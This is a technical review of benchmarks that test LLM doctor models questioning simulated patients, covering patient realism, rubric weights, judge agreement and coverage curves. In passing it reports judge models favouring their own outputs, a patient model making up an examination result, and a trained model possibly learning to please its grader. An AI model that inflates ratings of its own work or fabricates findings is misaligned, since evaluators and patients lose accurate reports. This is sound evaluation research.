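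Instructions alone may not stop a patient model from volunteering information. In *The Dialogue That Heals*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) told their basic patient model to reveal only what the doctor asked for, but let it see the whole record. GPT-4o-mini, acting as the doctor, obtained 51.3% of the facts. They then added a step that selected up to three relevant facts for each reply and showed the patient model only those. The share of facts obtained fell to 43.8%, which suggests that the basic patient had been volunteering information. Accuracy barely changed, from 57.6% to 56.8%, so the extra facts apparently weren't decisive.

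A very terse patient causes a different problem. In the same benchmark, the patient is told to repeat only the main complaint when asked about symptoms in general. Doctors often begin with an open question because patients may mention something the doctor wouldn't have thought to ask about. Here, an open question uses up a turn and gains almost nothing, so the test favours models that go straight to specific questions.

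### Vague, reluctant and untruthful patients

Gong, Wang and colleagues built their benchmark, MAQuE, to include patients who are harder to interview. It has about 3,000 simulated patients from 21 medical departments. Most come from MedQA and medical journals, and some are invented. The average record contains about 24 atomic facts, and the doctor model has ten rounds to obtain them.

After limiting disclosure, Gong, Wang and colleagues made the patients speak in vague or colloquial language. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 56.8% to 52.0%, and its coverage from 43.8% to 39.7%. They then added emotion and poor memory, so that a patient might be frustrated or unsure when a symptom began. Accuracy and coverage barely changed, falling to 51.4% and 39.5%. They always added the behaviours in this order, so the figures don't show what effect emotion would have on its own.

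MAQuE also compares how well models question patients. GPT-5 makes the diagnosis from every transcript, so a doctor model cannot make up for poor questions with good diagnostic reasoning. GPT-5 diagnosed 40.4% of cases correctly from the complaint alone and 85.2% from the full record. GPT-4o's questions led to the highest accuracy among the doctor models, 69.2%. Accuracy was 55.5% with questions from DeepSeek-V3, which asked only about five per patient, and 65.0% with questions from Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model that used nearly all ten rounds.

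*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) used 85 cases from AgentClinic to test five kinds of difficult patient behaviour, each in a milder and a stronger form. For every case, a language model wrote the patient's script, which specified, for instance, which facts to hide. Five doctor models each questioned a cooperative patient, patients showing each of the ten forms alone, and patients showing six combinations, for a total of 7,225 consultations. Average accuracy with the cooperative patient was 78.8%. The table shows how much each behaviour changed that average, in percentage points.

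| Aspect of behaviour | Milder form | Change | Stronger form | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | Vague | +0.7 | Incoherent | +2.4 |
| Understanding of the illness | Partial | −5.9 | Complete denial | −10.3 |
| Consistency | Occasional contradictions | −3.1 | Fabricating | −22.4 |
| Disclosure | Reluctant | −2.8 | Withholding | −9.9 |
| Attitude | Impatient | −6.6 | Domineering | −8.2 |

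Fabrication lowered each model's score by between 18.8 and 30.6 points, and it was the only behaviour with a statistically significant effect on all five models. It lowered coverage by only about 6 points. The models still collected most of the true facts, but they also collected false ones that pointed to another disease. A doctor model can often recover a withheld fact by asking more questions, but further questions to the same patient do little to expose an invented symptom.

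Incoherent patients did not lower accuracy, partly because their long replies disclosed slightly more than the models had asked for. By contrast, vague language lowered accuracy by almost 5 points in MAQuE. But MAQuE also told those patients to answer in one or two short sentences, and its doctor model was weaker and had half as many turns. The short answers may have contributed as much to the loss as the vague language did.

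Luo and colleagues also tested whether two behaviours together do more damage than their separate effects would predict. If the effects were independent, the expected accuracy for a pair would be:

expected accuracy = (accuracy with A × accuracy with B) / baseline accuracy

For fabricating and withholding, this gives 56.5 × 68.9 / 78.8, or about 49%, but the models scored 40.2%. They did worse than predicted on all three pairs that included fabrication, and close to the prediction or slightly better on the three pairs without it.

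In one case, a 59-year-old man has benign positional vertigo, short spells of dizziness that start when he moves his head. All five models diagnosed it when he either made up facts or withheld them, but not both. When he did both, four of them diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a temporary interruption of the blood supply to the brain. He was hiding how short the episode was and what had set it off, the two facts that would have exposed the false story. The fifth, Qwen 3.5 Plus, got the case right after asking whether the dizziness began when he rolled over in bed.

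Qwen also carried out a head-movement test, and the patient reported that it brought the dizziness back. *MedDialBench* leaves examination findings out of its patients' records, so the patient model apparently made up this result. It happened to be correct, but the separate registry in *Hx2Dx* is meant to prevent this.

### A repeatable patient or a realistic one

To compare doctor models fairly, researchers need a patient who behaves the same way with each one. Ravenda and colleagues run their patient model at temperature 0, which makes it choose the most probable wording every time, so the same question at the same point in a conversation should get the same answer. Luo and colleagues fix the patient's behaviour for the whole consultation and acknowledge that they put control ahead of realism. Real patients remember things late, change their story or open up to a doctor they have come to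 trust.

In MAQuE, a language model updates the strength of the patient's emotion after each question, so a confrontational doctor model can end up with a more upset patient. This is closer to a real consultation, but it makes low coverage harder to interpret, because the doctor model may have chosen the wrong questions or asked the right ones in a way that upset the patient.

Realistic behaviour also depends on whether the patient model plays its assigned role. Before their main experiment, Luo and colleagues gave four models the role of a very difficult patient and checked for nine specific behaviours. Claude Opus 4.5 showed all nine, two other models showed six and five, and GPT-5.1 showed two, coming across as a slightly reserved but cooperative patient. Schmidgall and colleagues had a similar problem with GPT-4, which openly refused to act out gender bias in 25 of 215 consultations.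 If a doctor model's accuracy barely drops with a difficult patient, the patient model may not have played the role fully.

Luo and colleagues run the same cases with a cooperative patient and with several difficult ones, which keeps the comparison controlled and shows whether the models' ranking depends on how the patient behaves. With the cooperative patient, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 82.4%. With a patient who fabricated information, they scored 60.0% and 63.5%. Across the 85 cases, Gemini went from leading by seven cases to trailing by three, though a three-case difference doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is better at handling false information.

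## How the model's questions are scored

A patient interview has no answer key like an exam's, because there is no single correct way to question a patient. Researchers who want to score a doctor model's questions as well as its final diagnosis therefore have to decide in advance what the model should find out.

### From a guideline to a rubric item

The rubric in *MedDialogRubrics* begins with a knowledge graph, a network of medical facts that can include diagnostic pathways from clinical guidelines. For each invented patient, the system retrieves the part of the graph relevant to the case. A language model then uses that part to write several alternative lists of questions the doctor should ask.

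Another model scores each list for relevance, completeness, clarity, lack of repetition and agreement with the evidence. To pass, a list must reach a set score and also pass a yes-or-no check that it covers the warning signs guidelines tell doctors to look for, contains no unsafe or irrelevant questions, and ties every item to the evidence. If a list fails, a further model revises it based on the reasons it failed and resubmits it, up to a fixed number of times.

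Three human experts then review the items one by one. Each expert votes to keep or delete the item and can suggest changes. An item needs at least two votes to keep it. Gong and colleagues then merge overlapping items and revise the wording to reflect the experts' comments.

The experts can delete and edit items, but the procedure has no separate step for adding one. If no language model had generated a question about other partners for the man with painful urination, that question could easily be missing from his rubric, and a doctor model that asked it would get no credit.

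The finished items fall into six categories. The table gives an example item from each for the man with painful urination. The items and weights are invented for illustration.

| Category | Possible item | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Social and lifestyle factors | Sex with anyone other than his girlfriend, including on trips | 3 |
| Urgency and triage | Fever, chills or back pain | 3 |
| Description of the symptom | When the pain began and whether it is getting worse | 2 |
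| Telling possible diagnoses apart | Discharge or sores | 2 |
| Medical history and individual risk | Drug allergies and earlier infections | 1 |
| Effect on daily life | Trouble sleeping or working | 1 |

### What the weights do

The judge model marks each item as satisfied or not satisfied, and the score for the case is the weighted share of satisfied items:

S = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of item *i*, and mᵢ is 1 if the judge marks the item as satisfied and 0 if not.

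Suppose model A asks about the first three items in the table and model B asks about the last four. The weights add up to 12. Model A earns 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 points, or 67%, and model B earns 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 points, or 50%. If every item counted the same, A would score three out of six, or 50%, and B four out of six, or 67%, so their order would reverse even though the transcripts are the same. If the top two items had a weight of 2 instead of 3, the models would tie at 60%.

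In this example the weighted order is easier to defend, because B never asked about other partners or about signs that the infection had spread. Real models can also do well on minor items and badly on important ones. Jiang and colleagues point out that in Ismail and colleagues' five difficult cases, the models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the critical ones, which carried the top weight of 5. More than half of the critical criteria were not met by any model.

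Weights only partly solve this problem, because a model can still make up for a dangerous omission by asking enough minor questions. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend capping the score of any model that misses a safety-critical item. If missing the question about fever capped the score at 40%, model B would drop from 50% to 40% and model A would keep its 67%.

The formula in *MedDialogRubrics* doesn't match its description. Gong and colleagues describe the score as the sum of "all positive and negative weights" divided by the sum of the positive weights alone, but their formula divides by the sum of all the weights. The two give the same score when all weights are positive. But suppose the rubric above also had an item worth −2 for a harmful question. A model that satisfied every positive item and avoided the harmful question would score 12/12, or 100%, by the description and 12/10,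 or 120%, by the formula.

All six categories describe things a doctor should ask, so the published scores probably use only positive weights. But the written description of the scoring is closer to HealthBench's scheme, which includes negative points. Gong and colleagues also list safety penalties among their evaluation steps but give no formula for them.

### Counting facts, items or questions

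*Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* measures coverage by counting the facts that come out during the consultation. Its Information Coverage Rate (ICR) is:

ICR = |Ê ∩ E| / |E|

E is the set of relevant facts in the case record, Ê is the set the doctor model has collected, and the vertical bars mean the number of facts in a set. A model that collects 9 of 24 relevant facts has an ICR of 37.5%. The simulated patient must list the facts each reply uses, and test results come back word for word, so a program can count the facts without a judge model. The count still depends on the patient model, which could pick the wrong fact or overlook one that answers the question.

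Every fact has the same weight in this measure. GPT-5-mini, which split the cases into facts, was told to break up all the information it received and was not asked to drop anything irrelevant. For the man with painful urination, learning about his mother's rheumatoid arthritis would therefore raise the ICR as much as learning about the unprotected sex on his trip. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* acknowledges that different sets of facts can justify the same diagnosis and that experts may disagree about which ones are necessary. The ICR also includes examination and test results, whereas the doctor models in *MedDialogRubrics* only take a history, so their coverage measures only their questions.

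Neither measure directly penalises a doctor model for questions that lead nowhere, but *MedDDC-Eval* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) does. Its 170 test cases come from Chinese hospital records and online consultations. Fifteen medical annotators wrote the questions that a doctor should ask in each case and rated their importance on three levels. Only questions with the top rating became targets, with a median of eight per case, and every target counts equally. In the table above, only the two items weighted 3 would be targets, and model A would cover both while model B would cover neither.

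To score a consultation, a language model first extracts the doctor's questions from the transcript. It then proposes which targets each question could match, allowing for different wording. An ordinary program makes the final pairs, using each question and each target at most once and finding as many pairs as possible. If the doctor model asked *m* questions, the case has *n* targets and the program finds *k* pairs, then:

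precision = k / m

recall = k / n

F1 = 2k / (m + n)

Recall is the same as unweighted coverage of the targets. Precision is the share of the doctor's questions that matched a target, and F1 combines the two. Zhang and colleagues add up the counts from all cases before calculating F1, so cases with many targets have more influence. The eight systems they compared had F1 scores between 40.3% and 58.8% on the cases from hospital records.

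Suppose a case has eight targets. One model asks eight questions and matches five targets, and another asks 16 and matches six. The second model has higher recall (75% against 62.5%) but lower precision (37.5% against 62.5%) and a lower F1 (50% against 62.5%). It would therefore rank above the first model on a benchmark that reports coverage but below it on one that reports F1.

One more question raises the expected F1 only if its chance of matching a new target is greater than half the current F1, or k/(m + n). For the model at 62.5%, the chance has to be above 31%. A sensible question about a rare but dangerous disease could therefore lower a model's score if the annotators had not made it a target. Zhang and colleagues accept that a valid consultation can differ from their reference list.

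The three measures treat the same behaviour differently:

| What happens | Weighted coverage in *MedDialogRubrics* | ICR | F1 in *MedDDC-Eval* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor repeats a question | No credit, and a turn lost | No credit, and a turn lost | Lower precision |
| The doctor asks something irrelevant | No credit, and a turn lost | No credit, and a turn lost | Lower precision |
| The doctor asks several things at once | Can satisfy several items | At most two facts from the patient | One match for each question extracted |
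| The patient volunteers a fact | Depends on the judge | Counts as collected | Target removed from that consultation |

Bundled questions show the difference most clearly. A doctor model could ask the man in one turn about fever or back pain, about discharge or sores, and about other partners. A judge using the weighted rubric could mark three items as satisfied, for a score of 67% after that turn alone. In the ICR test, the two-fact limit on replies would leave at least one of these questions unanswered, and the doctor model's instructions also forbid combined questions.

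In *MedDDC-Eval*, the number of targets a turn can match depends on how the language model divides it into questions. If the model extracts three questions, they can match three targets, but if it treats the whole turn as one question, that question can match only one. The annotators could also combine related points, such as fever and chills, into one target so that a doctor model does not score lower for asking about them together.

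The names researchers give these measures can mislead. Gong and colleagues plot one quantity against the number of turns, but call it precision, diagnostic accuracy, match rate and rubric coverage in different places. They conclude from it that the best model misses nearly half of the criteria, which makes sense only if the quantity is coverage. A model that asked two good questions and stopped could have high precision as Zhang and colleagues define it.

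### How often judges agree with experts

Coverage scores also depend on whether the judge model correctly identifies when an item has been met. Gong and colleagues tested three judges, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, against human experts on 300 cases. They report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "satisfied" and "not satisfied" verdicts. When the three judges decided by majority vote, macro F1 was about 75% to 79%, depending on which doctor model conducted the consultation.

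Gong and colleagues also tried two other voting rules. Under unanimous voting, an item counts as satisfied only if all three judges say so. This rule missed more of the items the experts considered satisfied, and it generally lowered F1. Liberal voting, which requires only one judge, agreed best with the experts, with an F1 of about 79.6% on GPT-5's consultations. Gong and colleagues still chose majority voting for their main results because the liberal rule risks giving credit for questions the doctor model never asked.

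Adding judges seems to have helped less than it could have. If each judge were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time and clearly beat the other two rules. Instead, it did slightly worse than the liberal rule. The judges may make many of the same mistakes, or they may all be too strict, which the liberal rule would partly correct.

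Some agreement between judges and experts would also occur by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for a judge that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Gong and colleagues report over 76% agreement between their automated scoring and the experts. If the experts and the judges each marked half of the items as satisfied, chance alone would produce 50% agreement. Kappa would then be (0.76 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.52, which is a much weaker result than 76% suggests.

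Raw agreement also exceeds kappa in other tests of judge models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) examined 21 judges on MT-Bench, a general test of chatbot conversations, and found a difference of 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points. The difference averaged 23.7 and 10.2 points on two other benchmarks, so readers can't estimate kappa by subtracting a fixed amount from raw agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, describes a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59.

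The review also describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. An agreement figure therefore means little unless readers know how disagreements among the experts were settled. Jiang and colleagues want every automated clinical score to be reported with a chance-corrected measure of agreement.

### How judge errors change a gap

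An imperfect judge can make the gap between two models look smaller than it is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the expected score as:

expected score = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × θ + (1 − q₀)

Here θ is the true share of satisfied items. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of satisfied items it marks as satisfied. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of unsatisfied items it marks as unsatisfied. If the judge treats all models alike, the term 1 − q₀ is the same for each and cancels out of the difference between two scores. The gap between the scores is then the true gap multiplied by q₁ + q₀ − 1.

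Take a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and two doctor models whose true coverage is 55% and 35%. The expected scores are 63% and 51%, so a gap of 20 points becomes one of 12. Errors of this kind don't favour either model, and on average they neither create a gap between equal models nor reverse their order. If researchers know the error rates, they can recover the true value:

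θ = (score + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

For the stronger model, this gives (0.63 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 55%. In practice, Lee and colleagues estimate the error rates from a sample that humans have also marked. The same calculation works for weighted coverage if the judge is equally reliable on important and minor items.

If the judge's errors differ from one doctor model to another, equally good models can get different scores. Suppose two models each satisfy half of the items, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% for one model, but 70% and 90% for the other. The judge would score the models at 60% and 40%, even though its macro F1 would be about 80% for both. Similar F1 scores across doctor models, like the 75% to 79% in *MedDialogRubrics*, therefore don't prove that the judge treated them equally. The error rates in this example are extreme, but smaller differences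 could still reverse the order of two closely matched models.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind on biology questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler measured each judge's quality as J = q₁ + q₀ − 1, the same factor that shrinks a gap. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, while Gemma 4 31B had 0.18 and 0.53. Both were much worse at marking Gemma's answers, so bias towards a judge's own model family can't be the whole explanation.

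Correcting the scores can make matters worse here. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with a single set of error rates, the less accurate model could be ranked first with high confidence. To detect this problem, researchers need human verdicts on a sample of each model's answers, so using a judge model saves less labour than intended.

### Judges that mark their own work

One reason a judge's errors might differ from model to model is self-preference, a tendency to rate its own output too highly. *MedDialogRubrics* is open to this bias because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are among both the doctor models being compared and the judges. The remaining judge, DeepSeek-V3, also plays the patient and shares a developer with DeepSeek-R1, another doctor model.

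Gong and colleagues do not make clear which judge produced the main curves. They write in their description of the set-up that DeepSeek-V3 evaluated the questioning, but later that the main leaderboard uses the panel's majority vote. If DeepSeek-V3 graded alone, GPT-5 and Gemini did not grade their own questions. But DeepSeek-V3 would then have interpreted each question twice, as the patient and as the grader, and could have made the same mistake both times.

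Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured self-preference on yes-or-no criteria like these. They had 12 models answer and mark HealthBench conversations, and used the majority verdict of five large judge models as the reference. After adjusting for each judge's overall strictness, they found that GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale, and the smallest Gemma 3 model scored its own nearly 11 points too high. Neither of the two Llama models clearly favored its own answers.

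Checking whether a doctor asked about fever is simpler than deciding whether a reply was well judged, so inquiry rubrics may leave less room for favouritism than HealthBench does. But Pombal and colleagues also found self-preference in a coding test where every criterion had an objectively correct verdict. On HealthBench, self-preference was stronger for criteria about emergency referral than for untagged ones, which is a concern for rubric items on urgency. In a separate test of instruction-following, a panel of five judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

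The closest evidence to an inquiry test comes from Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. Eight current models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, questioned simulated patients in 200 teaching cases. A model from outside these families, Mistral Small 3.1, played the patient. Each of the eight then ranked all eight consultations for every case without knowing which model had conducted them. For each transcript, Ansari and colleagues calculated:

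rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model's own judge

All the judges rank the same transcripts, so a model does not appear biased just because it conducts good consultations and ranks them highly. Claude Opus 5, for example, ranked its own full-length consultations above 88.4% of its competitors', but the other judges also ranked them highly, and its rank bias was only 0.47 places. The average bias across all eight judges was between 0.53 and 0.62 places and did not clearly change as the consultations got longer. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 0.89 places on average, and Qwen 3.8 27B had the smallest, at 0.22.

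Hiding the models' names seems to do little to reduce the bias. In a related test with single answers to clinicians' questions, the bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. The judges presumably respond to style or to a familiar way of reasoning. Length was also strongly associated with rank. In consultations of four or more turns, a model ranked about three places better when its side of the conversation was twice as long. Longer consultations may have been better, but Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so their results compare judge models with one another and not with doctors.

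Bias of this size is unlikely to explain the largest gaps in *MedDialogRubrics*, where coverage differs by up to 20 points between models. Even a 5-point bonus would leave most of a 20-point gap, and under majority voting GPT-5's vote for its own item counted only if another judge agreed. The order of two models a few points apart is much less certain, particularly when both are also judges.

Zhang and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and include no DeepSeek model among the eight systems they compare, which avoids the most direct conflict of interest. However, one of the eight is their own trained version of Qwen3-32B, and a newer DeepSeek model supplied the feedback during its training. The trained model's F1 for questioning rose by 9.1 points on the hospital-record cases, and part of that gain could come from learning to ask questions in a form that DeepSeek models tend to score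 favorably.

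## What coverage shows turn by turn

A coverage curve plots coverage against the number of turns taken. It shows how early the doctor model obtained information, which a coverage score at the end of a consultation does not. One model may ask its most useful questions first, while another asks them just before it runs out of turns. The order matters to a patient who leaves early, and it affects scores on a benchmark with a low turn limit.

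### Final coverage, gain per turn and mean coverage

If every rubric item has the same weight, coverage after turn t is:

Cₜ = items obtained by the end of turn t / all items for the case

The gain on a turn is the amount by which coverage rises:

gₜ = Cₜ − Cₜ₋₁

A model can't lose an item it has already obtained, so the gain is never negative, and the curve for a single consultation can only rise or stay flat. Averaging coverage over all T turns of the budget gives one number that rewards early questions:

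mean coverage = (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T) / T

*A Proactive Multi-Agent Dialogue Framework for Assessing Social Language Disorder Traits* (2026) is about conversations meant to bring out language traits linked to autism. It uses a version of this average called "area under the coverage curve".

Suppose a case has ten items and a limit of 12 turns. The table shows how many items two models hold after each turn.

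| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Model A has higher coverage for the first nine turns, but Model B ties it at turn 10 and finishes ahead, 60% to 50%. A still has the higher mean coverage, 45% to B's 30%. If the patient were equally likely to leave after any of the 12 turns, mean coverage would equal the expected coverage when the patient leaves. Final coverage is the better measure if every consultation runs to the end and the diagnosis comes only then.

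The turn limit can also change which model looks better. With a limit of eight turns, A would do better on both measures. With 20 turns, B would obtain all ten items if it kept up its pace, and its mean coverage would be higher than A's, 50% to 47%.

Mean coverage needs a rule for consultations that end early. The autism study averages over only the turns that took place. If model A stopped after turn 4 because it had nothing useful left to ask, its average would be 35%, but asking eight more questions that added no coverage would raise it to 45%. Carrying the last value forward to the end of the turn budget removes the advantage of asking useless questions.

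Zhang and colleagues instead measure speed by averaging the rounds in which a doctor model first matched each target question, giving round t a weight of exp(−0.15(t − 1)) so that late matches count for less. In the example, the average is about 2.0 for A and 5.3 for B. Their timing score is 1.0 for any average up to 2 and drops to 0.6 by an average of 5. But the average includes only the targets the model found. A model that matched one target in the first round and none afterwards would get the full timing score, so the score has to be read together with coverage.

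### Four models in MedDialogRubrics

Gong and colleagues report how four doctor models' questioning scores changed with the number of turns. Each model received the whole conversation so far at every turn and could end the consultation at any point within a 12-turn limit. The instructions stated which aspects of the consultation would be evaluated, so low scores are unlikely to result from missing information about the task. The table shows these results beside the MedQA scores that Vals AI lists for models of the same name.

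| Model | Coverage during the consultation | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Peaks near 52% at turns 9 to 10 | 93.14% |
| GPT-5 | Below 30% at turn 4, then keeps rising | 96.32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Levels off near 40% | 90.80% |
| Qwen3-235B | Levels off at 30% to 35% | 90.62% |

Each patient has about a dozen items, so Gemini's 52% is roughly six items in nine or ten turns. GPT-5 passes DeepSeek-R1 by turn 9 and has its best result at the end. Gong and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 is more cautious or exhaustive and needs more context before it can ask precise questions. The curve would look much the same if GPT-5 asked about background details first and the important items later. A separate curve for the items with the highest weights would help tell these explanations apart.

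Gong and colleagues attribute the early plateaus of the other two models to poor planning. In their view, these models don't revise their list of possible diagnoses, so they fail to find the next relevant question. That is plausible, but a curve would also flatten if the model repeated itself or ended its consultations early, and the coverage figures don't show which happened.

### Does MedQA hide the difference?

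Gong and colleagues write that differences between models like GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B "might be marginal" on static benchmarks such as MedQA, whereas their curves show a difference in coverage of up to 20 points. They did not run MedQA on the four models. MedQA is saturated for the newest models, but the MedQA scores from Vals AI don't support their choice of example. GPT-5 leads Qwen by 5.7 points, and Qwen makes two and a half times as many errors. With 2,000 questions per model, a gap of about 1.5 points would already be unlikely to arise by chance.

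DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen fit the argument much better. Their MedQA scores differ by 0.18 points, or fewer than four questions in 2,000, but their coverage differs by roughly 5 to 10 points. The 20-point difference appears to be between Gemini and Qwen, which are 2.5 points apart on MedQA.

The two strongest models also change order. GPT-5 beats Gemini by 3.2 points on MedQA, but Gemini has higher coverage for most of the consultation. This reversal is better evidence that the two tests measure different abilities than a wide gap would be, because a test that only widened the gaps between models would keep them in the same order.

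These comparisons assume that both groups tested equivalent models. Vals AI tested an experimental release of Gemini 2.5 Pro and listed "Qwen 3 (235B)" without a version. Gong and colleagues used the Instruct-2507 version of Qwen, which answers without a long reasoning phase, whereas DeepSeek-R1 was built to reason at length. If Vals AI's Qwen score came from a reasoning version, the near-tie with R1 on MedQA would not apply to the model that questioned the patients.

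### Reading the curves with care

Gong and colleagues name the vertical axis inconsistently, which matters because precision and coverage can change very differently over time. *Note2Chat* (2026), for example, defines precision as the number of relevant findings obtained divided by the number of questions asked. By that definition, model A in the worked example would fall from 125% after turn 4 to 42% after turn 12, while model B would end at 50%. Model A's precision would exceed 100% at turn 4 because its first question brought out two items.

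Another reason to read the curves as coverage is that Gemini's score in *MedDialogRubrics* stabilises after its peak, whereas precision of this kind must fall once a model stops finding anything new.

The turn count is also unclear. The limit was 12 turns, yet GPT-5 has its best result at "13+". The count may include the patient's opening complaint or the doctor's closing message. This uncertainty affects GPT-5 most, because the description of it as a late improver is based partly on the "13+" result.

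Four models are too few to establish how MedQA scores relate to coverage in general. The curves also have no error bars, which matters more for points that average fewer consultations. If individual case scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over all of the roughly 4,700 cases has a standard error of only 0.3 points. An average over 50 long consultations has a standard error of 2.8 points, and two such averages would have to differ by almost 8 points to be statistically significant.

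A more serious problem is if each point groups consultations of the same length instead of following the same consultations from turn to turn. Suppose a model questions 100 patients. With 50 of them, it stops after six turns at 30% coverage. With the other 50, it reaches 50% coverage by turn 6, then asks six more questions that don't raise coverage.

Average coverage across all 100 consultations, with the final value carried forward for those that have ended, is 40% at both turn 6 and turn 12, so the questions between those turns added no coverage. A graph of coverage by consultation length would show 30% at turn 6 and 50% at turn 12, wrongly suggesting that the later questions helped.

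The same effect can produce a false decline. If a model finishes easy cases after six turns with 60% coverage and difficult ones after 12 turns with 40%, a graph of coverage by consultation length falls by 20 points, even though coverage never fell within any single consultation.

Some details suggest that Gong and colleagues grouped consultations by length. They describe their graph as showing results "relative to the length of the consultation", and a category such as "13+" is a natural one for the longest consultations. If Gemini's score drops after its peak, the curve can't be following a fixed set of consultations, because their coverage can't fall. But the description of Gemini's score also fits a curve that levels off. If they did group by length, GPT-5's late rise might reflect which patients it questioned for longest rather than what its later questions found.

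### Changing the turn limit for the same cases

*Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* avoids this selection effect by running the same cases under different turn limits. Qwen2.5-72B diagnosed cases adapted from medical journal reports, both as an ordinary doctor model and with a procedure called REFINE. Under REFINE, the model collects findings, summarises them and proposes a diagnosis. A further step checks whether the findings support that diagnosis and, if they don't, lists what is missing so that the questioning can resume.

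Coverage and diagnostic accuracy rose steeply over the first few turns and then levelled off. Coverage usually did so slightly later than accuracy, so the last facts a model collected seldom changed its diagnosis. REFINE did better on both measures at every turn limit and kept improving for longer. With the benchmark's usual limit of 16 turns, the ordinary version obtained 55.5% of the facts and diagnosed 10.0% of the 200 cases correctly. REFINE obtained 73.8% and diagnosed 18.5% correctly.

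The limit on what the simulated patient reveals can't explain why the ordinary version's coverage stopped at 55.5%. The cases have about 21 facts on average, of which only eight come from the patient and the rest from examinations and tests. At two facts per reply, four well-aimed questions could obtain those eight. The same underlying model covered more with REFINE, which confirms that more of the facts were obtainable. The plateau therefore reflects the limit of this model's unaided questioning, although the experiment covers only one model and one source of cases.

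Coverage in this experiment measures how well a model asks questions, while the share of correct diagnoses also depends on how well it reasons. Other tests have tracked only final accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy in *AgentClinic* stopped rising after 20 exchanges, and *MedRoundsQA* (2026) reports that accuracy levels off after about 6 to 12 turns.

*KlinikeBench* (2026) also varied a limit, but its limit counted tool calls as well as dialogue. Patients still took at most ten turns. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed under a strict criterion.

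| Model | 32 steps | 45 steps | 60 steps | No limit on steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 28% | 34% | 32% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34% | 36% | 40% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20% | 26% | 22% | 26% |

All three models did better with no step limit than with a limit of 32, but none improved at every stage. The percentages are all even numbers, which would fit a sample of 50 tasks. In that case, each dip would be only one or two tasks and could easily be chance. Since the limit on the patient's turns stayed the same, the extra steps gave the models more room to use tools but little or no room to ask more questions.

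A coverage curve is also easier to interpret next to the curve for a fixed checklist of questions asked of every patient. *DiagTrace* (2026) compares how much of the recorded evidence each model and a checklist obtained in the same number of turns, across 16 cases. GPT-4.1 mini beat the checklist by only 2.2 percentage points, Claude Haiku 4.5 by 9.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 15.9 and Kimi K2.5 by 20.7.

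On the full benchmark, Claude and Kimi obtained almost the same share of the evidence, 66.5% and 66.1%. Their leads over the checklist may differ because one used more turns, which would have given its checklist more turns too. With 16 cases, the difference could also be due to chance. There is little sign that GPT-4.1 mini collected more evidence by adapting its questions to the patient's replies.

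### Information gained per question

Coverage gives a fact the same credit no matter when the model obtains it. In a real consultation, the answer to a question may be predictable from what the patient has already described. *MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how much each turn reduced uncertainty about the diagnosis.

They built their benchmark from 35,792 anonymised online consultations in 17 clinical departments in China. A doctor model has up to 20 turns to question a simulated patient. After each turn, a separate small language model, DistilBERT, reads the conversation and assigns a probability p(d) to every possible diagnosis d. The uncertainty that remains is the entropy:

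H(p) = −Σ p(d) log p(d)

If four diagnoses are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. A reply that rules out two of them and leaves the others equally likely lowers it to 1 bit, a gain of 1 bit. Qiao and colleagues count any increase in uncertainty as zero and average the gain over the turns before diagnosis:

average gain = (1/T) × Σ max(0, H(pₜ₋₁) − H(pₜ))

Here T is the number of turns the doctor model took before it gave a diagnosis. DistilBERT estimates the probabilities for every consultation, so the score measures how well a doctor model asks questions, and the model can't raise it by reasoning better from the same conversation.

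Across the 19 models, the average gain per turn ranged from 0.015 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.038 for Gemini 3 Pro. In real consultations it was 0.2825, more than seven times Gemini's. Shorter consultations explain little of that difference. Even if Gemini used all 20 turns, its total gain would be at most 0.76, and a real consultation with the average gain per turn would pass that on its third turn.

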